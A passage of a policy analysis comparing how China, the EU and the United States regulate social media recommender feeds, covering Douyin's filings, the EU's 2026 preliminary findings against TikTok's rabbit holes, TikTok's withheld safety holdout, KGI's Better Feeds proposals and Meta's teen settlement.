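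Known enforcement also leans towards generative AI. In July 2024 officials in Chongqing ordered several websites to stop offering generative services that had not passed a security assessment or completed a filing. In September 2025 the CAC publicized ten cases, one of which concerned the safety assessment of synthetic media, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration of China published typical network security cases* (2025). These cases show that the state acts when required assessments or filings are missing, but they give little evidence of whether anyone has checked a registered feed against its description.

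An official may find it hard to tell whether a company really carried out the checks it reports on its recommender. A Chinese commentator whose article CSIS translated contrasts this with policing illegal posts, where a single banned post reveals a failure of moderation, whereas a recommender's effects appear only in statistics, over a long time and many users. The commentator adds that engineers often cannot trace a deep-learning model's prediction back to its causes. That matters less for checking the weights given to those predictions in ranking, which are often plain numbers that an inspector could read even if the predictions could not be explained.

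### The 2024–2025 campaign and Douyin's explanation

The CAC put more direct pressure on feeds in November 2024 with the campaign that gave companies three months to correct algorithms that create information cocoons. On 30 March 2025, after the deadline, Douyin's president Han Shangyou announced a website called the Douyin Safety and Trust Center. TechNode's *ByteDance's Douyin reveals algorithm amid government push to tackle online platform issues* (2025) reported that the site set out the recommendation algorithm's principles and how it predicts behaviour.

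The Chinese site Ganhuoku gave more detail. Douyin said that it estimates the probability of various user actions and combines several objectives, which is consistent with the weighted score that other platforms use. It also described a review system in which staff and software check videos in up to three rounds. The more traffic a video attracts, the more often they check it and the stricter the standard becomes. A reviewer can therefore stop a video from spreading even if the ranker scores it highly, which the 2022 filing did not reveal. If reviewers apply official values, those values could shape the feed without having any weight in the score.

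On another page, Douyin denied that it makes people famous by pushing their videos. It credited users' choices and said it cares about their experience, so it does not force content on them. This is hard to reconcile with a legal duty to promote official values on prominent pages, unless Douyin meant only the personalized feed. An outsider could check this with a log of manual interventions, but the public explanation is the company's own account.

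In *Douyin, Xiaohongshu, Other Platforms Tweak Algorithms as China Cracks Down*, Dou (2025) reported in May that Douyin had added a tool for evaluating content preferences and that Xiaohongshu, a social shopping app, and other platforms had begun to overhaul their algorithms. The new tool changes how Douyin works, but that alone does not show that anyone's feed became more varied.

### The 2026 negative list

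In January 2026 the CAC issued a trial "negative list" of algorithmic practices that apps for food delivery, ride-hailing, freight, shopping, travel and tickets should avoid. In February it met representatives of 19 platforms and urged them to fix the listed problems, according to MLex's *China tightens algorithm oversight of lifestyle platforms with new push* (2026). Concern about workers was already public in 2020, when a magazine article about the dangerous deadlines that algorithms set for delivery riders caused an outcry. Sheehan credits the article with the protections for gig workers in the 2022 Provisions.

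On 8 May the CAC reported its results, which Xinhua's *China pledges to step up algorithm governance on lifestyle service platforms* (2026) summarized. Meituan, JD.com, the ride-hailing company Didi and others had introduced 63 measures. The CAC said platforms had made delivery times more flexible and largely stopped fining riders for late orders. Several promised not to assign work according to gender, age or past orders, and not to vary the price of the same purchase according to a customer's browsing history or spending power.

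An inspector can use riders' pay records to check a platform's claim that it has abolished fines for late orders, without understanding the dispatch algorithm. A single deduction for lateness would disprove it. No single video could prove that Douyin had failed to spread "positive energy", because the Provisions don't say how much is enough.

Some items on the list are harder to check. To test for unfair prices, an inspector can look up the same product from two accounts at the same moment, but the platform may respond that the conditions differed because one account had a voucher. Bias in assigning orders is even harder to test for, because a company can remove gender from its data but leave in working hours or routes that differ between men and women. The inspector would then have to compare the orders offered to similar male and female riders in the same place. Even so, each rule describes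 a practice that someone could look for. A rule on feeds could be just as checkable if it reserved a fixed slot for approved items.

According to the May report, some platforms had corrected only selected problems, and others were unwilling to act before their competitors did. The regulator promised further inspections where necessary. The report's headline figure of 63 counts what companies introduced, so it doesn't measure how much riders' lives improved. If the aim is safer work, the evidence would be accident rates or the number of riders who still feel they have to speed.

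### What a filing can prove

A filing records only how a company says its algorithm works. An inspector can use it as a baseline, for example to check whether Douyin inserts a random item each time or uses data it did not list. But the public part contains no weights, and unless the confidential part does, ByteDance could double the weight on viewing time without having to update its filing. The public description also doesn't show what people saw or whether it benefited them.

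Outsiders may underestimate what the regulator knows. Its inspectors can demand records that no researcher will see, and the Provisions require them to keep trade secrets confidential, so a thorough inspection of Douyin might never become public. Sheehan and Du see the registry as a beginning, since officials can learn what to ask for next from even a thin description. They recall that China's early internet controls also looked clumsy, until the state had learned enough to tighten them.

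When ByteDance staff met the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) to explain their algorithms, they had to use metaphors and simplified language, according to one report. With better engineers and full access to Douyin's records, the CAC could establish both how the ranking works and what users see. But because the CAC sets the goal, judges whether companies meet it and keeps the evidence, its findings would persuade only people who already trust it.

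Better access would help less with measuring outcomes, because Douyin's logs record how long someone watched but not whether they enjoyed it or felt compelled to keep watching. Researchers would learn more by changing the feed for some people and asking how they fare. They could do this without ByteDance's help by asking a random half of their volunteers to turn personalization off, using the switch that the Provisions require. In *Algorithmic Personalization and Digital Addiction*, the economists Gao, Gao and colleagues register a plan for a field experiment on Douyin.

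## TikTok's For You feed under European law

TikTok is ByteDance's app for markets outside China, and it works much like Douyin. Its main screen, the For You feed, plays one video after another and picks each to suit the viewer. In the European Union, TikTok has to comply with the Digital Services Act (DSA), a 2022 law that requires the largest platforms to look for harms their services may cause and reduce them. The DSA doesn't name any values for feeds to promote.

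On 6 November 2026 the European Commission, the EU's executive body, announced a preliminary finding that TikTok had failed to do this. The Commission objects to "rabbit holes", long runs of similar videos that may damage a viewer's mental health even though each video is legal. Officials said this was the first time EU regulators had directly challenged the engagement-based recommender of a major social media platform (Martin, 2026, *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful ‘rabbit holes’*).

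### A duty to reduce risks

The DSA's strictest duties apply to platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. These companies must assess four kinds of "systemic risk" every year. *Measuring Risk* (Chapman and Steinberg, 2026) lists them as illegal content, harm to fundamental rights, threats to elections and public debate, and harm to public health and minors, including mental wellbeing. Article 34 requires a company to consider how its recommender contributes to these risks, and Article 35 requires it to adopt "reasonable, proportionate and effective" measures against them.

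Article 38 requires the same platforms to offer at least one version of each recommender that does not use profiling, meaning automated analysis of a person's data to predict what they like. That version should not create a rabbit hole based on someone's own viewing. But the personalized feed can remain the default, so the option does little for a user who has not noticed the problem or does not want to stop watching.

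The European goal is easier to test than China's duty to spread positive energy, because researchers can ask people about their mood or measure their sleep. But the DSA is hardly more exact than China's rule about how much is enough. In *Can EU Action Against TikTok Rabbit Holes Lead to Real Social Media*, which draws on research by Amnesty International, Dittmer (2026) calls slow enforcement the law's great weakness. The process starts with the platforms' own reports, and regulators then have to prove a breach without clear standards. Dittmer wants binding design standards that companies must prove they meet.

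The penalties are far heavier than China's. The Commission can fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover. ByteDance reportedly hoped for sales of up to $186 billion in 2025 (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk*). Sales at that level would put the maximum fine at about $11 billion. The highest fine in China's Provisions is 100,000 yuan.

### How TikTok assessed its own feed

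In its 2025 risk report, TikTok accepted that repeatedly viewing similar videos may harm wellbeing even when every video follows its rules. It calls this risk "Concentrated Content". Its main safeguard, which it calls dispersion, uses a set of models to avoid recommending similar videos in a row on certain themes. According to Chapman and Steinberg, these themes include "mental health narratives" and dieting and fitness videos that are close to extreme.

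Isola (2026), in *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?*, points out that TikTok does not state how much repetition the models allow. The company writes only that it "adjusts risk tolerance based on the latest information", which could describe a feed where one in five videos is sad or a feed where one in fifty is.

TikTok rated its "Online Engagement Risks" as Medium-High before safeguards and Medium after them. The rating covers rabbit holes, overuse, social comparison and dangerous challenges together, so readers cannot tell how TikTok rates rabbit holes alone. To support the lower rating, TikTok cited videos it had removed after users reported them, including 20,766 under its policy on suicide and self-harm. Isola objects that dispersal deals with videos that stay on the platform. The number of removals cannot show whether a user still gets a fifth video on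 the same theme.

TikTok also reported that 2,619,937 people in the EU had filtered out hashtags or keywords by March 2025. This figure counts the people who used a control but doesn't show what happened to their feeds. Isola would judge the safeguards by how often, and for how long, users receive harmful sequences. Those measurements would establish exposure, but we would need separate evidence to tell whether people feel better once the sequences get shorter.

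### The findings of November 2026

IT-Online notes that the Commission opened its proceedings against TikTok on 19 February 2024. Martin reports that its investigators obtained company records and studied about 20,000 videos with mental health specialists and people who understand system design. They deliberately chose videos that broke neither the law nor TikTok's rules. Officials cited "what I eat in a day" and "SkinnyTok", a trend about being thin, as examples. One such video may do no harm, but an official told journalists that "hundreds or even thousands" of them in a row affect people's mental wellbeing.

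The Commission preliminarily concluded that TikTok had not properly assessed how its algorithm may lead users into rabbit holes, and that its safeguards did not work well enough. Bot Mutiny's *TikTok For You Feed Breaches DSA, EU Finds* (2026) quotes the Commission's explanation that when a user keeps watching or liking videos on a topic such as weight loss, the system treats this as positive interest and recommends more. The table gives the Commission's view of three safeguards and evidence that could confirm or refute it.

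| Safeguard | Preliminary finding | Evidence that would test it |
|---|---|---|
| Dispersal of similar videos | It does not reduce repetition enough. | The length of same-theme runs in feeds with and without dispersal |
| Refreshing the feed | It helps only briefly. | The old theme's share of the feed in the weeks after a refresh |
| Tapping "not interested" | It stops working after a while. | The theme's share after several taps, including for users who keep watching such videos |

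The Commission says that tapping "not interested" has little effect because the algorithm prioritises viewing time. Some invented numbers show how this could happen. Suppose a recommender scores each video by doubling the predicted chance that a user will finish it, then subtracting the predicted chance that they will tap "not interested". A diet video with chances of 0.8 and 0.3 scores 1.3, while a cooking video with chances of 0.5 and 0.02 scores 0.98. The diet video ranks first despite a 30% predicted chance of rejection. The weight on rejection would have to rise from 1 to more than 2.1 for the cooking video to overtake it.

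TikTok's internal documents are a good place to look for evidence of such a mechanism. Investigators need to see what appears on screen to establish exposure, so an official was probably right that the testing "didn't really need access to the exact algorithm". The total of 20,000 videos is harder to interpret, because officials have not said how many accounts received them or whether real people were using those accounts. The strength of the evidence depends on both. One American teenager's account, which TikTok later reviewed, received 7,563 videos in two weeks, or about 540 a day. At that rate, one account would receive 20,000 videos in 37 days. Amnesty's research offers some independent support. Dittmer reports that a few sad videos could lead a child's account to a stream of depressive ones, some about suicidal thoughts, in less than an hour.

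The claim about harm is the hardest to prove. People who already feel low may look for sad videos, so a link between watching them and distress does not show that the feed made anyone feel worse. But the DSA requires companies to reduce risks, so the Commission does not have to show that a rabbit hole injured a particular user. That seems a sensible standard for preventing harm, but the Commission could win its case without anyone having measured how much a different feed would help.

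### What TikTok would have to change

The Commission wants TikTok to rely more on what users say they want and to stop using viewing time to decide what to recommend. It also wants controls that are easier to find and use, and regular testing of the algorithm.

If TikTok stopped using viewing time, it would lose a signal that people often give unintentionally, since someone may stop at a disturbing video because it is disturbing. But the Commission also complains about the effect of likes, and a ranker could create the same rabbit hole from likes, comments and shares. Explicit signals can also lead to harmful recommendations, because a teenager with an eating disorder may sincerely ask for diet videos.

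A firm limit on repetition would cover both cases, because it would apply regardless of which signal led TikTok to recommend the videos. If repetition causes the harm, spreading similar videos further apart, with a published limit, seems a more direct remedy than explicit signals, which would mainly help people who want to get away from a theme and cannot. However, videos about recovering from anorexia may comfort someone who is ill, and software that sorts by theme may not reliably distinguish them from videos that encourage the illness, so a limit could apply to both. The Commission stresses that it is not asking TikTok to remove anything, but people who make recovery videos could still lose viewers.

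TikTok rejects the findings. A spokesperson called the Commission's statements "fundamentally inaccurate" and said they "distort our platform's architecture". The company says it gives users "direct and intuitive control". TikTok can now examine the investigation file and reply in writing, and the Commission will consult the European Board for Digital Services, which brings together national regulators. The Commission can issue a final decision and a fine only after these steps.

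### Addictive design

In February 2026 the European Commission issued preliminary findings on TikTok's addictive design. It objected to infinite scroll, autoplay, push notifications and the personalized recommender, and said that constantly rewarding users with new videos could put them in "autopilot mode". The Commission suggested disabling infinite scroll over time, adapting the recommender, and adding effective screen-time breaks, including at night. TikTok called the Commission's description of its platform "categorically false".

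Documents from American lawsuits suggest why screen-time tools may achieve little. According to Chapman and Steinberg, a senior TikTok executive was willing to accept a 5% drop in time spent among minors and excessive users, and product teams tracked the tools to keep them within that limit. The 10% of 13- to 17-year-olds who used the app most spent more than four hours a day on it, so a 5% drop at that level would be about 12 minutes. If the limit worked as described, a tool that helped these teenagers cut their time by a third would have exceeded it. Most of the documents came from the companies' opponents in court, and the companies had not yet had a full chance to present their own evidence.

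The other recent European cases have less to do with ranking. In July 2026 the Commission issued preliminary findings on TikTok's protection of minors' accounts. In April it preliminarily found that Meta had not done enough to keep children under 13 off Facebook and Instagram (Galissaire, 2026, *Where Does the KIDS Act Fit in the EU’s Digital Rulebook?*).

### The users TikTok left unprotected

TikTok has run an experiment that could help settle the argument over dispersal. Bloomberg Businessweek revealed it in August 2026, using a confidential document from the American lawsuits. The Next Web's *TikTok withheld a safety fix from millions, document shows* (2026) summarizes the report. In 2021 TikTok changed its algorithm to stop showing users large amounts of harmful content, but kept a holdout group of 10% of American users, about 15 million people, on the old version for up to a year. TikTok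 called the test a "backtest".

TikTok wanted to know whether the safer feed reduced "stickiness", the tendency of users to keep coming back. *Senators demand answers from TikTok About ‘depraved’ experiment* (Carville, 2026) quotes the document as calling the choice "a delicate balance across safety and the ability to measure impact on DAU". DAU, or daily active users, is the number of people who open the app on a given day.

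The press accounts give the purpose of the test but not its results, such as whether people with the safer feed opened the app less often or how much less repetition they saw. Senators Marsha Blackburn and Richard Blumenthal wrote to TikTok asking for the full results, including the effect on repetitive content, by 1 September (Senator Blackburn's office, 2026).

TikTok's staff wrote the document in March 2023 to review the account of Chase Nasca, a 16-year-old from New York who died by suicide in February 2022. TikTok had randomly placed him in the holdout group on 25 January, and the staff noted that the protection "did not take effect on this user by design". Of the 7,563 videos he saw in his last two weeks, 73% had themes such as sadness or personal struggles but did not break TikTok's rules, and almost 10% broke them.

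These figures show how concentrated a feed could become without the protection, but not how much the protection would have changed his feed or whether it would have saved his life. A researcher could estimate the change to his feed by comparing accounts in the two groups that had watched similar videos before the test began. TikTok assigned users at random, and events such as a celebrity's death or a new dieting trend would have reached both groups, so longer runs of sad videos in the holdout group would suggest that the missing protection was the cause.

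TikTok's records could therefore show whether dispersal worked in the United States in 2022, although the current European version may differ. TikTok could tell whether users felt better only if it had also surveyed both groups.

### The ethics of withholding a safeguard

TikTok says the test was routine and that it has since refined its methods. In a New York court filing, it confirmed that some users in its tests may continue to receive "the original experience", but denied that this makes the platform less safe for them. Attorney General Letitia James, who is suing the company, alleges that TikTok made these users' experience "less safe by design", according to Claims Journal's *TikTok Accused by NY of Running Secret Safety Tests on Teens* (2026).

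TikTok's denial is awkward for its European case. The company can hardly present dispersal to the Commission as its main safeguard against rabbit holes unless dispersal makes feeds safer, and if it does, people without it had a less safe feed than everyone else. TikTok could reply that dispersal has improved since 2022, which would be a reason to publish newer results.

The best defence of the experiment is that a safeguard has to be tested to find out whether it works. Doctors give some patients in trials a placebo for the same reason, but they ask for consent, watch for harm and stop the trial if one group does much worse. In December 2021 TikTok announced that it was testing ways to avoid clusters of similar videos. The senators complain that it did not disclose it was withholding the protection from a tenth of its American users, or that these included minors.

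The blog Pixel Envy finds it odd that TikTok gave the new feature to 90% of users at once, when Google usually starts with a small group. The blog takes this as a sign that TikTok already expected the change to be an improvement. That may be true, but starting small would have left even more people on the old feed at first. The test's length and its inclusion of children seem more serious problems than the split.

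The holdout group was also larger than it needed to be. Precision grows with the square root of the group's size, so ten times as many people narrow the margin of error by a factor of only about 3.2. Suppose half of TikTok's 150 million American users opened the app on a typical day. With 15 million people in the holdout group, TikTok could measure a difference in that share to within about 0.03 percentage points. With 150,000 people, the margin would be about 0.25 points, which still seems precise enough to decide whether to keep a safety feature. Detecting a very rare harm would take a larger group, but withholding a safeguard is also hardest to justify when the harm is rare and severe.

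TikTok's own reviewers recommended cutting the group to under 1% of users and the test to seven days. A former leader on TikTok's trust and safety team told Bloomberg that the group was too large and should have excluded minors and content such as videos about suicide. A smaller group is clearly better, but the seven-day limit may not be, because a week is too short to detect harm that builds up slowly. For this reason, KGI asks companies in its *Better Feeds* proposals for holdouts of twelve months or more.

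Whether an experiment is acceptable may depend on what the company withholds. Few people would object if TikTok kept a random group off a new feature meant to increase viewing, and checked over a year whether everyone else slept worse. If the company already believes a safeguard works, it could compare two versions of it so that no one goes without protection. It could also introduce the safeguard to users in random order over a few weeks, and leave children and anyone whose feed is already full of distressing videos out of the experiment.

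New York also alleges that TikTok deceived users who tried to reset their recommendations. *TikTok gave teens, children placebo safety feature in experiment, New York alleges* (Jones, 2026) describes 2023 tests of the reset tool, "Algo Refresh". Thousands of users, including teenagers, allegedly switched it on without knowing that their version did nothing. A product manager objected internally that a placebo group "completely conflicts" with a feature about transparency and control.

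Placebo controls have a scientific purpose. Even a fake control can please users, as Stray and colleagues note, so a company that only asks whether users like a control may overrate it. But the lawsuit says TikTok compared time on the site and advertising revenue. A placebo group helps isolate a tool's effect on those measures, but they are poor measures of whether the tool helps someone escape a rabbit hole. TikTok has broadly denied New York's allegations and says it regularly tests new features to see how they work in practice.

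### Should the Commission's tests stay secret?

European officials say they must keep their testing methods secret so that platforms cannot game them. Volkswagen, for example, gamed emissions tests by selling diesel cars with software that recognized a test and reduced pollution only while it was running. If TikTok knew that the Commission's test accounts watched ten diet videos to the end and then tapped "not interested", it could clean up the feed of any account that behaved that way and leave other feeds unchanged.

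TikTok has to be able to contest the evidence. If investigators had watched only diet videos for hours, for example, the company could fairly object that few real teenagers behave like that. Its right to examine the investigation file should help, but under Article 79 of the DSA that right does not cover the Commission's internal documents, so TikTok may not see every detail of how the tests worked.

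The public has less information about the case. The Commission chose the case, designed the tests and will decide whether TikTok broke the law. The Cyberspace Administration of China combines similar roles. The Commission can more easily persuade outsiders because it must publish its final decision, which TikTok can challenge in the EU's courts. But unless it also publishes a method that others can repeat, researchers won't be able to check whether another platform does better or whether TikTok has improved.

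The Commission could publish its standard while keeping its test accounts secret. It could explain how it decides that two videos share a theme, how long a run of videos on one theme must be to count as a rabbit hole, and how often its experts agreed. It could also report how many accounts it used and what share of them ended up in a rabbit hole. It would hide only which accounts it runs, when it runs them and exactly how they behave. It could release test scripts once it had replaced them.

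Publishing the standard would tempt companies to aim for it, but often that would do no harm. If TikTok knew the limit on sad videos and kept every user's feed below it, it would have obeyed the rule. It would be a problem, though, if TikTok met a limit on diet videos by replacing them with gym videos that carried the same message. Outside researchers who knew the standard could look for such substitutions, with help from the DSA's data access provisions.

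### The KIDS Act

On 17 September 2026 the European Commission proposed the EU KIDS Act (Keeping Internet Digital Spaces Accountable and Trustworthy), which would set more specific rules for children. One aim of the Commission's *Proposal for EU KIDS Act* is a common age limit of 15 for opening an account on certain social media and video platforms without a parent. Galissaire explains that 13- and 14-year-olds could have only a limited "mini account" that a parent sets up and supervises.

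One clause would, in Martin's paraphrase, prohibit platforms from "relying solely on engagement signals to recommend content to children". Officials said the TikTok investigation directly inspired the clause. The rules on design, including those on recommenders, would apply unless a platform had established that the user was over 18. An adult who had not gone through an age check would therefore get the children's version of the feed.

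If the final text says "solely" or "alone", a company might satisfy it by adding a second signal with very little weight. In the earlier two-video example, A led because users were more likely to finish it, and B overtook it only when the "worth the time" prediction had a weight of more than two thirds. With a weight of 0.01, the recommender no longer relies solely on engagement, but A still leads by 0.602 to 0.405, so the child sees the same video first.

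A company might not need to add a signal, because recommenders already use facts that are not engagement, such as a user's language and location. On the loosest reading, TikTok would comply without changing anything. A company may also predict survey answers mostly from behaviour, as Facebook does when it predicts whether a video matches a viewer's interests. Lawmakers would have to decide whether such a prediction counts as the child's stated preference or as engagement.

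A court might reject these tactics. EU judges usually interpret a law in light of its purpose, and a weight of 0.01 would defeat that purpose. Article 9 of the proposal would also bar designs that are intended or likely to encourage compulsive or excessive use by minors, whatever signals they use. But a company could spend years arguing about either point, and children could keep getting the old feed during that time.

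A more exact rule could require a child's stated preferences to change the feed by a certain amount. An inspector could have the company run its ranker twice on the same pool of videos, once with those preferences and once without, and compare the top 20 results. With the token weight, the lists would be almost identical. No user would need to be shown the second list, so this check would avoid the ethical problem of TikTok's holdout group. It would show only whether the preferences affected the ranking. Finding out whether children were better off would still take a study of the children.

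The clause may change, because the European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member governments, have to agree on a text before the proposal can become law. Dittmer still described it as a proposal in mid-November. Galissaire expects few new enforcement mechanisms for social media, because the Commission and national regulators would use the powers they already have under the DSA.

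## American proposals and settlements on users' wellbeing

The United States has no federal law like the DSA, but individual states have passed laws and sued platform companies, and outside experts have tried to define a better goal for the companies. In March 2025 the Knight-Georgetown Institute (KGI) published *Better Feeds*, which asks companies to build recommenders for "long-term user value" instead of short-term engagement. KGI's *Fixing the Feeds* (2025), a commentary on the proposals, defines this value as outcomes that match users' "deliberate, forward-looking preferences and aspirations".

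Under this definition, users set their own goals. One person may want to learn Spanish and another to laugh at cat videos after work, and a feed could serve both without an official deciding what is uplifting. But the definition covers only the user, not other people the feed may affect. A user may, after careful thought, want a feed full of insults aimed at a neighbour's religion. KGI lists polarization among the harms linked to engagement ranking, but serving everyone's considered wishes would not necessarily reduce it.

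### What KGI asks companies to do

The Knight-Georgetown Institute (KGI) wants companies to publish the data that each recommender uses and the weight given to each input. It also wants them to disclose how they measure long-term value and how they judge the teams that build the recommender. Otherwise, a company could publish a good wellbeing score while promoting engineers for raising viewing time. The EU's Digital Services Act already requires large platforms to state the "main parameters" of their recommenders, but according to KGI, none of these statements describes every data source or explains how the company judges success.

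The proposals on user choice would let people switch between several recommenders, at least one of them built for long-term value. People could also name the kinds of items they want or want to block, and companies would have to honour those choices. For minors, the recommender built for long-term value would have to be the default. KGI says a company that knows too little about what benefits minors in the long run must give them a non-personalized feed. KGI would like the same default for adults, but puts that in its guidance for other countries, where the law may allow more.

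Finally, companies would have to run their twelve-month holdout experiments continuously, have them independently audited and publish the overall results. The experiments should show whether a year's changes raised engagement but left people less satisfied.

Such a comparison measures only the effects of changes made during the year. If a company introduced autoplay five years ago, both groups have it, and the experiment cannot show whether it harms them. Holding back every change would also hold back any safety fix the company made that year, a problem that also arose with TikTok's holdout group. A law could avoid this by exempting urgent safeguards, but the experiment would then not measure their effects.

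The Knight-Georgetown Institute (KGI) followed the report in August 2025 with *Modular Legislative Components for Better Algorithmic Feeds*, which lawmakers could insert into other bills. In November it released a complete ten-page bill, the *Better Feeds Model Bill* (2025). Its opening findings state that many platforms "manipulate users into spending more time" than they would otherwise choose. This treats the problem as one of consumer protection, so a state does not have to claim that any particular post is bad.

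If a state turned KGI's guidance into law, a company could break it by keeping its weights secret, skipping a year's holdout or giving a 14-year-old an engagement-ranked feed by default. An inspector could easily check the first two, but the third is harder because the inspector would have to decide whether a feed counts as "optimized to support long-term value". A feed that gave only token weight to a survey prediction might pass, as it might under the EU's proposed KIDS Act.

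### Measuring whether people are better off

No single number measures long-term user value. KGI suggests using surveys and stated preferences to assess it, and treats regret and a feeling of lost self-control as signs that a feed is failing. Researchers can also use retention, meaning whether people keep using the service, or measure users' health directly.

| Measure | An example | How it can mislead |
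|---|---|---|
| Survey | A user rates a video or a whole week on the app. | The people who answer may differ from those who don't. |
| Stated preference | A user asks for more cooking and less dieting. | What people ask for can still harm them. |
| Later regret | The next morning, a user says whether they watched longer than they meant to. | People forget, or blame themselves instead of the feed. |
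| Retention | A user still opens the app a year later. | Habit, or friends who use the app, can keep an unhappy person there. |
| Sleep | A diary or a wristband records hours slept. | School, work and illness also affect sleep. |
| Clinical measure | A user completes a standard depression questionnaire. | Changes may be slow, and small effects require large groups. |

Sleep seems a particularly useful outcome to measure in studies of teenagers. The Knight-Georgetown Institute considers the evidence on social media and young people's overall wellbeing mixed, but finds clearer evidence that the apps displace sleep. Adolescents often report losing track of time on them late at night, and too little sleep can affect learning, depression and suicidal thoughts. The Institute infers that engagement ranking probably contributes to this loss of sleep, because companies use it to keep people on the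 app longer. An experiment could test this by changing only the ranking and measuring when people fall asleep.

The same feed can do well on some of these measures and badly on others. Suppose researchers give half of a group of teenagers a feed that gets duller after 10 p.m. Those teenagers sleep 20 minutes longer, but they report enjoying their evenings less and open the app less often. Averaging the three results would hide this conflict. The researchers should say before the experiment which result matters most, and report the others alongside it.

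People who leave the service can distort the results too. If 80 of 100 users rate the feed 4 out of 5 and the other 20 rate it 1, the average is 3.4. If a change then drives away the 20 unhappy users, the average rises to 4.0 even though nobody likes the feed any better. A fair comparison has to survey everyone assigned to each group, including people who stopped using the app. KGI's proposal for published averages would need such a rule.

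### What companies already know about other signals

Companies have been testing alternatives to engagement for years, mostly in private. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking*, by Cunningham and co-authors, began with a day-long workshop where people from eight platforms spoke off the record. The group then drew up about 20 propositions and gathered public evidence for each, including documents that Frances Haugen leaked from Facebook in 2021. Jonathan Stray and the former Meta employee Ravi Iyer, both co-authors, explained the findings to Hendrix (2024) in *Ranking Content On Signals Other Than User Engagement*.

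Engagement ranking keeps people coming back, and Stray thinks that someone who returns over months or years is probably getting something from the product. But the items that attract the most engagement, such as clickbait, are often of lower quality, meaning that raters would judge them poor for any viewer. Platforms therefore add other predictions to their ranking scores. For example, LinkedIn predicts whether a post shares knowledge and advice, and YouTube predicts whether people would call a video sensationalistic or authoritative.

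Stray and Iyer say that giving more weight to quality usually improves retention eventually. One piece of evidence is a 2019 Facebook experiment, the Minimum Integrity Holdout, which removed the quality terms from some users' feeds. Those users spent less time on Facebook. According to Iyer, such protections reduced engagement at first and took two years to show a benefit. A 12-month holdout could therefore have made a useful protection look harmful to engagement. KGI's 12 months is only a minimum, and this case suggests that some experiments should run much longer.

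The findings give companies a commercial reason to improve their feeds. But Stray says the group paid special attention to cases where the right choice for users was also good for business. This focus made sense for persuading companies, though it means the collection cannot show how often users' interests and profits conflict. Regulators most need to know about those conflicts, since companies have good reason to make profitable improvements without being ordered to.

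According to Stray, most controls are used by only 1% or 2% of people. A small cross on each Facebook and Instagram post gets more use because it is always in view, and taps on it correlate strongly with people's survey answers about the post. The low use of most controls supports KGI's emphasis on defaults, because nearly everyone will stay with the old recommender if a company puts a better one behind a menu.

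### State laws and chronological feeds

American legislators have mostly preferred simpler rules. Between 2023 and April 2025, state and federal lawmakers introduced more than 75 bills on algorithms, and more than a dozen became law. California and New York passed laws in 2024 that restrict "addictive feeds", meaning feeds personalized from a minor's data, unless a parent consents. A Minnesota law from the same year relies more on requiring companies to disclose information, including how they assess the quality of content.

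In September 2025, a federal appeals court rejected most of an industry group's challenge to California's law, partly because the outcome could depend on how each platform's feed works. Meta (2025) brought its own case against the law in November, arguing that its restrictions on personalized feeds violate the First Amendment's protection of free speech. New York's law takes effect 180 days after the state's attorney general completes the detailed rules. According to Jackson (2026), challenges to state laws on platform design had produced mixed results as of 5 September 2026, and some were still pending.

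The obvious alternative to a personalized feed is a chronological one, which puts the newest posts first. KGI calls the choice between chronological feeds and today's engagement-ranked feeds a false one. Research it cites suggests that chronological feeds can show people more abuse and more political and untrustworthy posts. They also reward spam. If a teenager follows ten friends who each post once a day and a shop that posts 30 times, the shop supplies 30 of the day's 40 posts. Personalization could rank the shop's posts lower, and can also help people find good posts from accounts they don't follow.

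Supporters of a chronological rule can reply that it is far easier to verify. A teenager can read the times on the posts, and one post out of order shows that the company has broken the rule. An inspector checking whether a feed serves long-term value needs the weights, the survey answers and a view about how much value is enough. Easier verification is a real advantage, though a company could follow the rule and still give users a feed they find worse.

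KGI does want minors to have a non-personalized feed when a company doesn't know what serves them. Mariana Olaizola Rosenblat of New York University suggested another compromise to Jackson, in which users select the topics, people and themes that their feed is built from. Users would at least know what they had asked for, so they could notice when the company ignored it.

### What Meta agreed to change

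In August 2026 California, Colorado, Kentucky and New Jersey took Meta to trial in Oakland, claiming that features of Facebook and Instagram drove children to use the platforms compulsively. Meta settled in the second week, on 26 August, before a verdict and without admitting wrongdoing. According to PPC Land (2026), the judge signed the consent judgment that day, which made the settlement enforceable as a court order.

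Accounts of the agreement differ on who signed it. The California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026) refers to 51 attorneys general. The Alabama Attorney General (2026) lists 47 states, the District of Columbia, Puerto Rico, American Samoa and the Northern Mariana Islands, also 51 in total. The digital rights group EFF (2026) adds Guam and counts 52. Texas reached its own settlement for $1 billion, while New Mexico and Florida did not join. Meta will pay at least $12 billion over ten years. The exhibits put the maximum at $17.2 billion, but about $5 billion of that depends on competitors accepting similar terms and payments.

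The main change to recommendation is that Meta must, within four months, let teenagers choose a chronological feed of posts from friends and accounts they follow. They must be able to reach the setting within three taps or swipes. Meta says it will remind them of the option from time to time, and a parent who supervises the account can require that feed. Teenagers will also be able to switch off autoplay.

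The personalized feed remains the default, and Rosenblat points out that the option applies only to the home feed. Meta can keep recommending content as before on the Explore page and in Reels, its short videos. The agreement also leaves infinite scroll in place, as Jennifer King of Stanford notes in *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement* (Bansal and Hendrix, 2026). If teenagers use the new option as rarely as people use most controls, at least 98 in 100 will keep the personalized home feed. The reminders and parents could lead more teenagers to switch, but changing the default would reach far more people.

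Most of the other terms limit when and how long teenagers use the apps. Teenagers can't open the apps between midnight and 6 a.m., except for messages, or use them for more than two hours a day, unless a supervising parent relaxes the limits. Videos of at least 22 minutes don't count towards the two hours. Teenagers will see prompts after every 15 minutes of continuous use, and Meta will pause the apps after 60 and 90 minutes in a day. A teenager could still watch 240 Reels of 30 seconds each in two hours. The limits might well help with sleep, but they don't prevent a harmful run of videos in the early evening.

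The agreement sets numerical limits for some other goals. Within two years, Meta's age-estimation methods must mistake no more than 10% of 16- and 17-year-olds for adults. For younger teenagers, the limit is 3% or 5%, depending on the method. The terms described by EFF and by Bansal and Hendrix include no comparable number for what the recommender shows, such as a maximum share of dieting videos or a minimum effect of a teenager's stated wishes on recommendations. In *Assessing the Landmark Meta Settlement* (Hendrix, 2026), Meetali Jain of Tech Justice Law says that the deal does not disrupt personalization, which she sees as the main driver of Meta's business.

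### What the auditor can establish

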